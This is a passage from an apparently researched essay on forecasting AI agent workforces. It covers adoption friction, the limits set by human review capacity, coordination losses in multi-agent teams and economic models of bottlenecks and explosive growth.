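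Johnston and colleagues use electricity as their main historical precedent, summarising "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines. Many owners at first replaced it with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was. The larger gains came after firms gave machines their own smaller motors, which let them arrange the floor to suit the work. That took decades, partly because rebuilding a plant was expensive.

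A firm that has an agent draft the same weekly report for the same three managers is doing something similar. It might gain more by dropping the report and giving the managers direct access to the data, but somebody has to notice this and persuade the managers.

"The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how such a period appears in economic statistics. Firms adopting a new technology spend time and money on training, new procedures and reorganisation. This work creates a valuable asset, but the statistics mostly don't record it as output. If an insurer takes ten of its 100 claims assessors off claims for a year to redesign the department, its measured productivity falls. Later the redesigned department settles more claims per person, and measured productivity rises above its old level. A graph of this fall and rise looks like the letter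 J.

The firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey might be near the bottom of such a curve. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, but on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. They might simply be optimistic, and even the gain they expect is small.

The J-curve describes what agents achieve more than how many are running. An insurer could run hundreds of agents throughout the year in which its productivity falls, so a lack of productivity gains is weak evidence that few agents are at work.

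### The argument that AI workers are different

AI workers might help redesign the firms that adopt them, which electric motors could not do for factories. Johnston and colleagues draw a more modest contrast with electrification. Factory owners had to replace durable equipment, whereas an office can try out a new way of working with agents at relatively low cost and go back to the old one if it fails. This should shorten the delay for digital work, but much less so for hospitals or chemical plants, where an experiment can do lasting harm.

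A stronger reply is that firms would have little to reorganise for what Aschenbrenner calls a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that would join a firm as a remote employee does. It would have an account, read the shared files, attend meetings and take instructions from a manager. Firms already know how to employ remote workers. Aschenbrenner expected firms to still be fitting earlier models into their work when the first drop-in workers appeared, and thought the value of AI to the economy might then jump.

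If he is right, surveys from 2026 measure friction for a different product. In Epoch AI's November test on its own work, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A firm that buys one of these models has to divide jobs into parts, decide which parts the model can handle and catch its mistakes. An AI worker that could do the whole job would remove much of that effort.

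Some of this friction would remain. Firms also have to wait for human employees to get passwords, and are liable for their mistakes. But a firm can set up a role once and use it for every copy of an AI worker. Codex already lets users store instructions and connections to other software as "skills" that colleagues can share. In March 2026, 5.4 per cent of active Codex users used a skill in a given week, and by June 26.6 per cent did.

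AI can do some of the integration as well. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when an experiment would not run. During 2026 they posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for such help. Fewer people also attended the in-person question sessions that several teams held, and one team stopped holding them. Staff at OpenAI report that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. An agent that can find out why an experiment fails could probably also connect an insurer's old claims system to a new one.

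Decisions reserved for people are harder to hand over to agents. An agent might take an hour to write the code that connects to a payroll system, then wait two weeks for someone to authorise its use. The firm could let agents grant such permissions themselves, but few security departments would agree, and they would have some reason to refuse.

New firms could avoid much of this, since they have no old systems to connect and no departments to reorganise. Consistent with this, Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. In the McKinsey figures, most of the recent growth in agent use was at large enterprises, but that doesn't contradict the idea that new firms have an advantage, because a small firm may be decades old.

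New firms can raise the number of running agents quickly only if they win a lot of business. Suppose new firms do 10 per cent of an industry's work and give agents 80 per cent of it, while older firms do the rest and give agents 5 per cent of theirs. Agents then do about 12.5 per cent of the industry's work, nearly two thirds of it at the new firms. If both kinds of firm kept giving agents the same proportion of their work, new firms would need 60 per cent of the market for agents to do half the industry's work. A software company might win that share in a few years. An insurer needs a licence, financial reserves and customers who trust it to pay, none of which it can get by running more agents.

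The evidence so far supports expecting fast adoption where a willing employer has digital work, gives agents broad access and can tolerate mistakes. It doesn't support expecting the same speed across the whole economy. The history of electrification doesn't justify assuming that every office will take decades either, since OpenAI's legal department needed only a few months.

### Checking as a limit

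Suppose one person can review 20 agent-days of work in a day, where an agent-day is eight hours of one agent's work. A firm with 1,000 reviewers can supervise 20,000 agents working office hours. Even if it rents enough chips to run 200,000, it can use only 20,000 unless it lets some work go out unchecked. If the agents work day and night, each produces three agent-days of work a day, and the limit falls to about 6,700 agents.

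The limit follows from a short formula:

number of agents = (reviewers × agent-days each can review) ÷ (agent-days each agent produces × share that people review)

Twenty agent-days per reviewer is plausible for some kinds of work. If OpenAI's researchers spent a quarter of their time supervising agents, its ratio of 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday would mean that a full day of supervision covers about 23 agent-days. But nobody has published how much time the researchers spend supervising, or how much of the agents' output they read.

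The number of agents people can supervise depends heavily on how much of the work they review. If they review only a tenth of it, the same 1,000 people can supervise 200,000 agents during office hours. Steinberger's three-person team, for example, ran 100 agents, or about 33 per person, and used them to review proposed code changes and search for security flaws as well as to write fixes.

Whether a firm can do this depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that 1 per cent of agent-days contain a serious error, that people review a tenth of the work and catch every error in it, and that an automated reviewer catches 80 per cent of the rest. At 200,000 agent-days of work a day, there would be 2,000 errors daily, and 360 would be missed. A company testing internal software might accept that, but a hospital would not. An automated reviewer may also be less reliable than it looks. The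 Center for AI Safety's automated judge approved nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human evaluators did.

Agents that need less help also raise the limit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed more of OpenAI's research tasks without human help in October than in March. The share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

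If a researcher moved from three-hour tasks in March to six-hour tasks in October, the amount of work attempted for each failure or request for help rose about 2.4 times. Capacity to run agents, growing 4.6 times a year, would have risen by about the same factor over those seven months, so human attention would just keep up. The example overstates how well reviewers keep up, because a six-hour task usually takes longer to check than a three-hour one.

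The averages hide large differences between tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of writing the software that serves models to users. One researcher might leave a dozen agents to monitor training runs but struggle to supervise two that write the serving software.

Reviewing work may already limit some AI companies more than producing it does. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. GRC Report concludes from Anthropic's findings that reviewing and understanding AI-written work may become a greater constraint than producing it. If so, such a company would gain more from better ways of checking work than from more agents. This limit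 applies even if the agents work together efficiently.

### Which number friction lowers

Organisational friction reduces the number of agents running but not the number the hardware could run, because a chip can serve the same number of agents whether or not an insurer has finished its security review. A forecaster who has estimated that a fleet could run 8 million agents should therefore keep that estimate and make a separate one of how many agents firms will use.

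The effect on the second estimate depends on what else the chips could be used for. In August 2026 OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI's reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) used 59 per cent less computing power on models of that class. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed and very few chips were left idle.

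The same can happen between firms. While computing power is scarce, an agent that a hospital can't yet use frees computing power for one at a software company. Suppose the chips that serve customers could run 3 million agents. If firms are ready to use 5 million, only 3 million run, and removing more friction would just lengthen the queue or raise the price. If firms are ready to use only 2 million, friction keeps the other million from running. Adding up the agents that slow-moving firms can't yet use would therefore overstate how much friction reduces the number running worldwide, though not the number running in hospitals.

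Prolonged friction can lower the ceiling on how many AI workers could run at once in later years, if disappointing revenue leads developers to order fewer chips. This might matter for a forecast for 2030, but it usually doesn't for next year, because manufacturers have already built or received orders for most of the chips that will be in use by then.

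## Coordination: whether a million AI workers do a million workers' work

A million agents can do a million times as much work as one if each assesses a different insurance claim, but almost certainly not if they are all trying to prove the same theorem. Some steps of the proof have to wait for others, the agents need time to share what they have found, and many of them will have the same idea. These problems lower the agents' effective labour without changing how many are running.

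### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a computer can finish a job with extra processors. The same arithmetic applies to workers. If a share *s* of a job is indivisible, then with N workers:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ N)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 days, and workers can divide 95 per cent of it among themselves. Nineteen workers finish the divisible part in five days and the rest takes one worker another five, so the job takes ten days. With 95 workers it takes six days, and with a million it takes five days and a few seconds. No number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one.

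Amdahl's law applies to a single job. While one agent works through the five days of work that can't be divided, the others can do other jobs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies these ideas to work with AI, cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply that extra processors let people take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. The law therefore matters a great deal for a forecast of when a particular vaccine will be ready, but much less for a forecast of the total output of a workforce with plenty of other jobs.

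The indivisible share can also change. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once.

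More equipment can have a similar effect. *ENPIRE* (2026), a robotics experiment, gave each additional agent its own robot, and the time needed to find a successful way to control the robots fell sharply. If the agents had shared one robot, most would have spent their time waiting for it.

### Time spent communicating

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because they all have to keep one another informed. A team of N workers has N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 45 for ten workers and 499,500 for 1,000. If every pair talked for one minute a day, each of the 1,000 workers would spend more than 16 hours a day talking.

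Large organisations avoid this by not having everyone talk to everyone. If workers talk only to their own manager and the people they manage, 1,000 workers need 999 links. Each worker has about two links on average, and that average is almost the same for a million workers. A hierarchy has other drawbacks. With ten people under each manager, an instruction from the top of a million-worker organisation passes through about six levels. But the number of possible pairs is a worst case, and a forecaster shouldn't treat it as typical of a large team.

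In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested both patterns on AI agents. They trained a model to work as a small organisation, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists and they all share files and a message board. On long software and trading tasks, agents spent 12 per cent of their working time on coordination with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. The share should have risen eightfold, to 96 per cent, if every agent had talked to every other, and to about 21 per cent in a pure hierarchy. The real teams were much closer to the hierarchy, with some extra communication between specialists.

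Some of that time was useful. Teams that hardly coordinated and teams that coordinated heavily both scored below average, and the best large teams spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time coordinating.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on application-development tasks, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total. These figures measure token use, not output, so eight is not necessarily the best team size. If the work is urgent, a team of 30 could be worth running even if each agent used more tokens.

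### Duplicated effort

Two researchers who independently make the same discovery have done twice the work for one result. Economists who study growth allow for this with an exponent, λ (lambda):

effective labour = N<sup>λ</sup>

If λ is 1, doubling the number of workers doubles their effective labour. Multiplying the number of workers by 10,000 multiplies their effective labour by only 100 if λ is 0.5, and by about 630 if λ is 0.7.

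Economists estimate λ by comparing the number of researchers in a field with how quickly its technology improved. But progress may also slow because the remaining ideas are harder to find, which the same models represent with a second exponent, β. When both the workforce and the technology grow steadily, economists can estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from the data. For example, λ = 0.5 with β = 1 fits as well as λ = 1 with β = 2. The commonly used λ values of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore depend partly on judgement about how much researchers duplicate one another's work.

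Estimates for AI itself are higher. Chan and colleagues find an average λ of 1.40 across three areas of AI research, which would mean that 10,000 times as many researchers provide 400,000 times the effective labour. This is hard to believe. The estimates measure the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, and computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that such estimates may credit software research with progress that came from more computing power.

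Even a correct value of λ may not apply to a very large increase in the number of researchers. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, whereas an AI developer might increase its research workforce by far more within a few years. Trammell argues that a field can usefully employ only so many researchers at any given time, and that the standard growth models leave this limit out. If so, the formula gives too high an answer for very large workforces.

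Applying λ to every kind of work is also a mistake. Trammell points out that doubling all the inputs to a factory produces at least twice as many goods, because the owner can always build a second identical factory. A second copy of a research paper, by contrast, is worth almost nothing. The exponent therefore applies to agents working towards a shared result, and the loss depends on how many of them share it. The table shows how much a million agents would get done in different arrangements, counting the work of one agent alone as 1.

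| How a million agents are arranged | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A million separate jobs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 projects with 100 agents each | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 projects with 1,000 agents each | 32,000 | 126,000 |
| One project | 1,000 | 16,000 |

A forecast that applies λ and then subtracts communication losses risks counting those losses twice. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that 10,000 times as many workers provide 100 times the effective labour, and the forecaster then takes off 30 per cent for meetings and messages. The estimate of 0.5 comes from the history of scientists who also went to meetings and waited for one another's results. Their lost time helps to explain why progress grew more slowly than their numbers, so λ already includes it. A further deduction makes sense only for time that AI teams lose beyond what those scientists lost.

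### Experiments with more agents

Since late 2025, researchers have measured some of these losses directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to about four, using nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Some teams had a coordinating agent, some discussed the work among themselves, and some did both. In others, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their answers.

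The results depended mostly on the kind of task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent. One member could read company filings while another looked for news. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, all the teams did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all the tests, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent on average.

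That average doesn't mean extra agents are useless. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing power as a single agent, so each member had less. Their experiment shows whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing power among several agents. But a company that rents more chips adds computing power with each agent.

In the same study, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

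Zarov and colleagues allowed larger teams to use more computing power. With eight specialists, their model scored 39.0 per cent on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, up from 23.8 per cent for one agent. Teams did better than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though not on those for coding. But a single agent allowed to think for as many tokens as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's average gain, so most of the improvement came from more computation. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

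In the same study, the amount of code that teams wrote grew in proportion to N<sup>0.41</sup>, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed goal, such as copying the behaviour of an existing program. Once a program meets a fixed goal, more agents have nothing useful to add.

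These exponents probably overstate the losses if read as values of λ. The count of specialists leaves out the chief executive, who also works. If output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, this way of counting would still give an exponent of about 0.73. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, since a good programmer often improves a program by deleting code.

The largest controlled experiment is *Agensh*, from Microsoft Research (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026). It gave between 1 and 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. Every agent used the same model, and none was in charge. The agents announced which part each would work on, shared their findings and merged their code.

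| Agents | Average of five programs | pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% of tests passed | 33.9% of tests passed |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Adding agents always raised the score, but far less than proportionally. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, eight times as many agents raised the score from 50.9 to only 55.1 per cent. The gain in score doesn't directly measure the gain in effective labour, because the last tests a program passes are usually the hardest and no score can exceed 100 per cent.

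The time that teams took to reach the same score is a better guide. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests at the half-hour check, while eight agents first did so at the check after an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. This figure is rough because the checks were half an hour apart and it comes from only one program. But it is some evidence that forecasters who use exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 are not too pessimistic about large teams working on one fixed task.

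Teams can be much larger than this. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth fluid flow can break down under the standard equations, which had been an open question for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort took 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The proof shows that thousands of agents can produce a single coherent result, but we can't tell how much their number helped, because nobody has reported what 100 agents would have achieved with the same model.

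### The search by 950 agents

Searching a database is much easier to divide among agents than writing a program or a proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System That Could Rewrite The Future Of Gene Editing* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences, or around 210 each. An agent examining one sequence doesn't need to know what another has found in a different one, and the agents duplicate no work if each is given different sequences.

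If 950 agents finished such a search in a day, one agent working at the same speed would need more than two years. λ is close to 1 for this kind of work, at least until the agents run out of sequences.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that an agent noticed the crucial pattern by eye. The pattern was a series of DNA repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. The other agents helped mainly by covering the rest of the database, so the search reached the right place much sooner.

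The agents had some human direction. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) similarly says the AI made the discovery mostly on its own, after researchers prompted the agents to search. Even high-level direction can matter a great deal, because it may include choosing which database to search and what to look for.

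Such guidance has little effect on how well the search divides among agents, since 950 of them can cover a database quickly whoever chose it. But it could limit a larger workforce, because if scientists had to decide where to look and which patterns were interesting, 95,000 agents would need the same scientists to make many more decisions. Finding out what the enzymes do also requires laboratory experiments, some of which must be done in sequence, and extra agents searching DNA wouldn't make those experiments any faster.

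### Why AI teams might lose less than human ones

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that human organisations are a poor guide to AI ones. His *What will automated firms look like?* imagines a company in which AI systems do all the work, including management. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes, Patel argues that most people think about how clever each model will be and overlook what AI systems gain collectively, because they can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved". (Distilling means training one model on the output of another.)

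Copying agents avoids one of the problems Brooks described: an experienced programmer has to stop work to explain the project to each new colleague. A firm whose agent has learned how its payroll system works can start 100 more agents with the same information. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Agents also have no careers to protect, so they have less reason to hide a failed experiment or keep a good idea to themselves. Trammell adds that they would presumably not leave to start a competitor, the way some human researchers do.

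The experiments support part of this argument. The agents in *Avalon-M1* could read a full record of any teammate's work, which few human colleagues would accept. During training, the share of teams in which one specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10 per cent to about 60 per cent.

But sharing information isn't enough by itself. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared several ways of organising agents trying to make programs run faster on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that were 1.9 to 27.5 per cent faster, measured by running time, than those of agents working independently. Their programs were also 1.3 to 33.9 per cent faster than those of agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. The second range reaches higher, so in at least one case sharing without roles must have been worse than working independently.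 A likely reason is that once one agent reports a promising approach, the rest adopt it too early.

Agents also don't cooperate automatically just because they have no careers. Zarov and colleagues rewarded every agent for the success of its whole team, then tested the model in a game where eight agents could each take a small, certain reward or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that tried to cooperate fell from 98 to 56 per cent over the course of training. The agents' reasoning increasingly raised the risk that the others wouldn't cooperate, a familiar problem in human organisations, but it did not become more selfish.

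Models also seem to need training to work in a team. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models without this training into the same kind of organisation, each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it had alone. Today's losses may therefore shrink as developers train more models to work together. None of these experiments gave the same task to human teams of different sizes, so the claim that AI teams lose less than human ones is still untested.

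### Why they might lose more

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that this could slow research even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that when nobody assigned tasks to parallel agents, they repeatedly built the same feature. The remedy was to have another agent review the results so far and give each worker a different experiment. Removing these assignments slowed progress in every comparison. In *Agensh*, agents avoided some duplication without a manager. One agent working on the video program FFmpeg found that its work overlapped with another's and switched to a different part of the job.

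Assigning tasks helps less if every agent runs out of ideas at the same point. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, with a gain of 21 per cent on one of them, but no better on a task in AI research. Progress then slowed on most of the tasks, even when the agents could communicate. In one test, 30 more proposals from each agent improved the result by only 1.4 per cent. Clearing the agents' history helped. On one task, a team that did this finished 15 per cent ahead of agents that worked in parallel and kept their histories. This suggests that agents run out of ideas at the same point at least partly because of what they have already read and tried, which is much easier to change than the model.

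Shared mistakes are more serious when copies check one another's work. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If three reviewers' mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. But if half of the errors a reviewer misses are ones no copy of the model would notice, about 5 per cent of all errors will get past three copies or a thousand.

Copies can find some of one another's errors. After several agents in *Agensh* approved a change to the programming language PHP, another agent using the same model found a case where the change failed, and its author corrected it. Zarov and colleagues found that choosing the best of eight independent attempts gave about the same average score as a team of eight, so the attempts can't all have been the same. But these results come from tasks where a program either works or doesn't, or where evaluators can compare an answer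 with a known standard. They don't show how often copies share an error that no test reveals, such as a wrong assumption about what a customer wants.

Developers could reduce this risk by using several models, or by training copies of one model differently. Trammell thinks that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can alter a neural network much more freely than a brain. A mixed team would lose some of the advantage of exact copying, since an agent can't pass everything it has learned to a different model as easily as to its own copy.

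## Whether a complex economy limits what more AI workers can add

Even a million agents that never duplicate one another's work can add little to the economy if other inputs are scarce. If agents could design a hundred times as many houses as architects do now, the number built would hardly change, because each house also needs land, a permit, bricks and an electrician. Economic complexity here means this dependence between tasks. Most output needs many inputs, and the scarce ones limit how much can be produced.

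### How scarce tasks hold back the rest

How much a scarce task limits output depends on how easily other tasks can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is infinite, one input can fully replace another, as two five-pound notes can replace a ten. If σ is zero, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so extra wheels don't produce more bicycles without extra frames. When σ is below 1, the tasks that get no extra labour cap total output, however much labour goes into the others.

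Suppose every task is equally important and starts with one unit of labour. AI then takes over a share *f* of the tasks and supplies A units of labour to each, while the other tasks have H units each. The standard formula is:

output = (*f* × A<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *f*) × H<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If half the tasks get 100 times as much labour and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5), or 1.98 times its old level. (When σ is exactly 1, output is A<sup>*f*</sup> × H<sup>1−*f*</sup> instead.) The table gives the increase for other elasticities.

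| Elasticity of substitution | AI does half the tasks | AI does 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50.5 times | 90.1 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 63 times |
| 0.61 | 2.7 times | 19.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 9.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying the number of AI workers on the same half of the tasks by another 100 raises output only from 1.98 to 2 times its old level. Extending AI to 90 per cent of tasks takes 1.8 times as many AI workers and raises output to 9.2 times its old level. The share of tasks that AI can do may therefore matter far more than the number of AI workers.

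In the table, the number of people on each remaining task stays the same. If everyone whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise to 3.9 times its original level with half the tasks automated, and to about 53 times with 90 per cent automated. Retraining people can therefore add more to output than a much larger AI workforce.

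### Baumol, O-rings and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. Manufacturing wages had risen because factories had become more productive, and orchestras had to pay more to keep their players, so concerts became more expensive. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease, in which work that doesn't become more productive takes up a growing share of spending.

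The same thing happens in the example above, where half the tasks are automated and the elasticity is 0.5. The automated tasks have 100 times as much labour as before but account for only about 1 per cent of all income, while a worker on one of the other tasks becomes 3.9 times as valuable. Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford University, applies Baumol's argument to AI and says growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

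Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 describes production in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product works only when all ten steps in making it go right, and nine of them go right 99 per cent of the time but the tenth only half the time, about 46 per cent of the products will work. Perfecting the nine good steps raises this to just 50 per cent. AI workers that excel at nine tenths of a job may therefore add little if the last tenth keeps going wrong.

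Jones combines these ideas in what he calls weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his comparison with computers. A desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. Average American income has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, both before and after computers arrived. Computers may still have contributed, since growth might have slowed without them.

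Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, then:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at Jones and Tonetti's preferred 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19 per cent, although their draft has 18. Conversable Economist also gives 19 per cent but describes the automated share as half of all inputs, and the formula would give 35 per cent for that share.

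Even the 19 per cent figure assumes that the displaced cognitive workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same approach would give a gain of about 48 per cent. Many accountants would be less productive as electricians than people already in the trade, so the true figure probably lies in between. A forecast should therefore not treat 19 per cent as the most that automating cognitive work could add.

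Jones and Tonetti's history of American business supports the idea that growth comes mainly from automating new tasks. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had improved at the same rate. But they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which makes their evidence for the idea much weaker.

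They also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than with a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. It then becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Weak links slow the acceleration in both cases, but they prevent an eventual explosion only if some are permanent.

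### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 per cent a year, because an economy can manufacture AI workers. An economy that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets less than twice the output, but if it can also double its workforce by making chips, it gets about twice the output and can spend part of it on doubling both again. New ideas raise growth further because every worker can use the same idea at once.

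Their simplest calculation leaves out any growth from new ideas. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. If that hardware could do everything an average American worker does, growth would exceed 30 per cent a year as long as the economy saved at least 20 per cent of its output, an ordinary rate. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

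The calculation assumes AI that can do whole jobs throughout the economy, so it doesn't contradict the weak-links calculations, which leave some tasks to people. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Jones (2026) accepts in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon that will happen and how much AI can add before then.

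*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of AI's contribution to economic growth. The lowest, from economists at the OECD, is about 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and the highest, from Epoch AI, is 30. Epoch AI's estimate comes from a model that includes bottlenecks.

### GATE

GATE, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, combines complementary tasks with a rapidly growing AI workforce. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on the model, describes a planner who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research. More computing power lets developers train models that can do more tasks and also lets them run more copies.

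For each task that AI can do, GATE counts digital workers in the usual way, by dividing the available computing power by the power one worker needs. That requirement varies by task. By default, a worker on the easiest task needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a year, a figure based on early programs that recognised printed characters. A worker on the hardest task needs 10<sup>24</sup>, about 30 times Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. GATE starts with 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year for running AI. If all of this went to one kind of task, it would supply 10 trillion workers for the easiest, about 300 million for one halfway up the scale, or 10,000 for the hardest, if an AI model existed that could do it.

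GATE also assumes that tasks slightly beyond the largest model trained so far take more computing power per worker. If a task needs a model with ten times as much training, today's model may still manage it by thinking for longer, but each worker then needs 100 times as much computing power. If the task needs more than about 300 times as much training, today's model can't do it, however long it thinks. A newly automated task therefore starts with few digital workers, and their number grows as developers train larger models.

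GATE adds together the digital and human workers on each task. It then combines the tasks using the formula above, with an elasticity of about 0.61, and combines the result with buildings, machines and other capital.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, reports growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 per cent a year while automation is under way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year once AI could do 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year once it could do between 50 and 70 per cent. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain about AI's potential, the rewards for research were lower and people could not change tasks. Even so, growth reached 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

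Much of this comes from the speed of automation. If AI labour is plentiful on every automated task, raising the share of tasks automated from 10 to 30 per cent at GATE's default settings increases output by about 50 per cent, before any extra investment in ordinary capital. That is growth of 22 per cent a year if the automation takes two years, but 4 per cent a year if it takes ten.

The elasticity matters almost as much. Using Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 instead of 0.61 cuts the same gain from about 50 per cent to 26 per cent. Epoch AI based its 0.61 on published estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, which measure how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high to describe substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, so labour appears easier to replace in the data than it is within a fixed set of tasks. GATE already increases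 the share of automated tasks separately, so its higher elasticity may partly double-count this adjustment.

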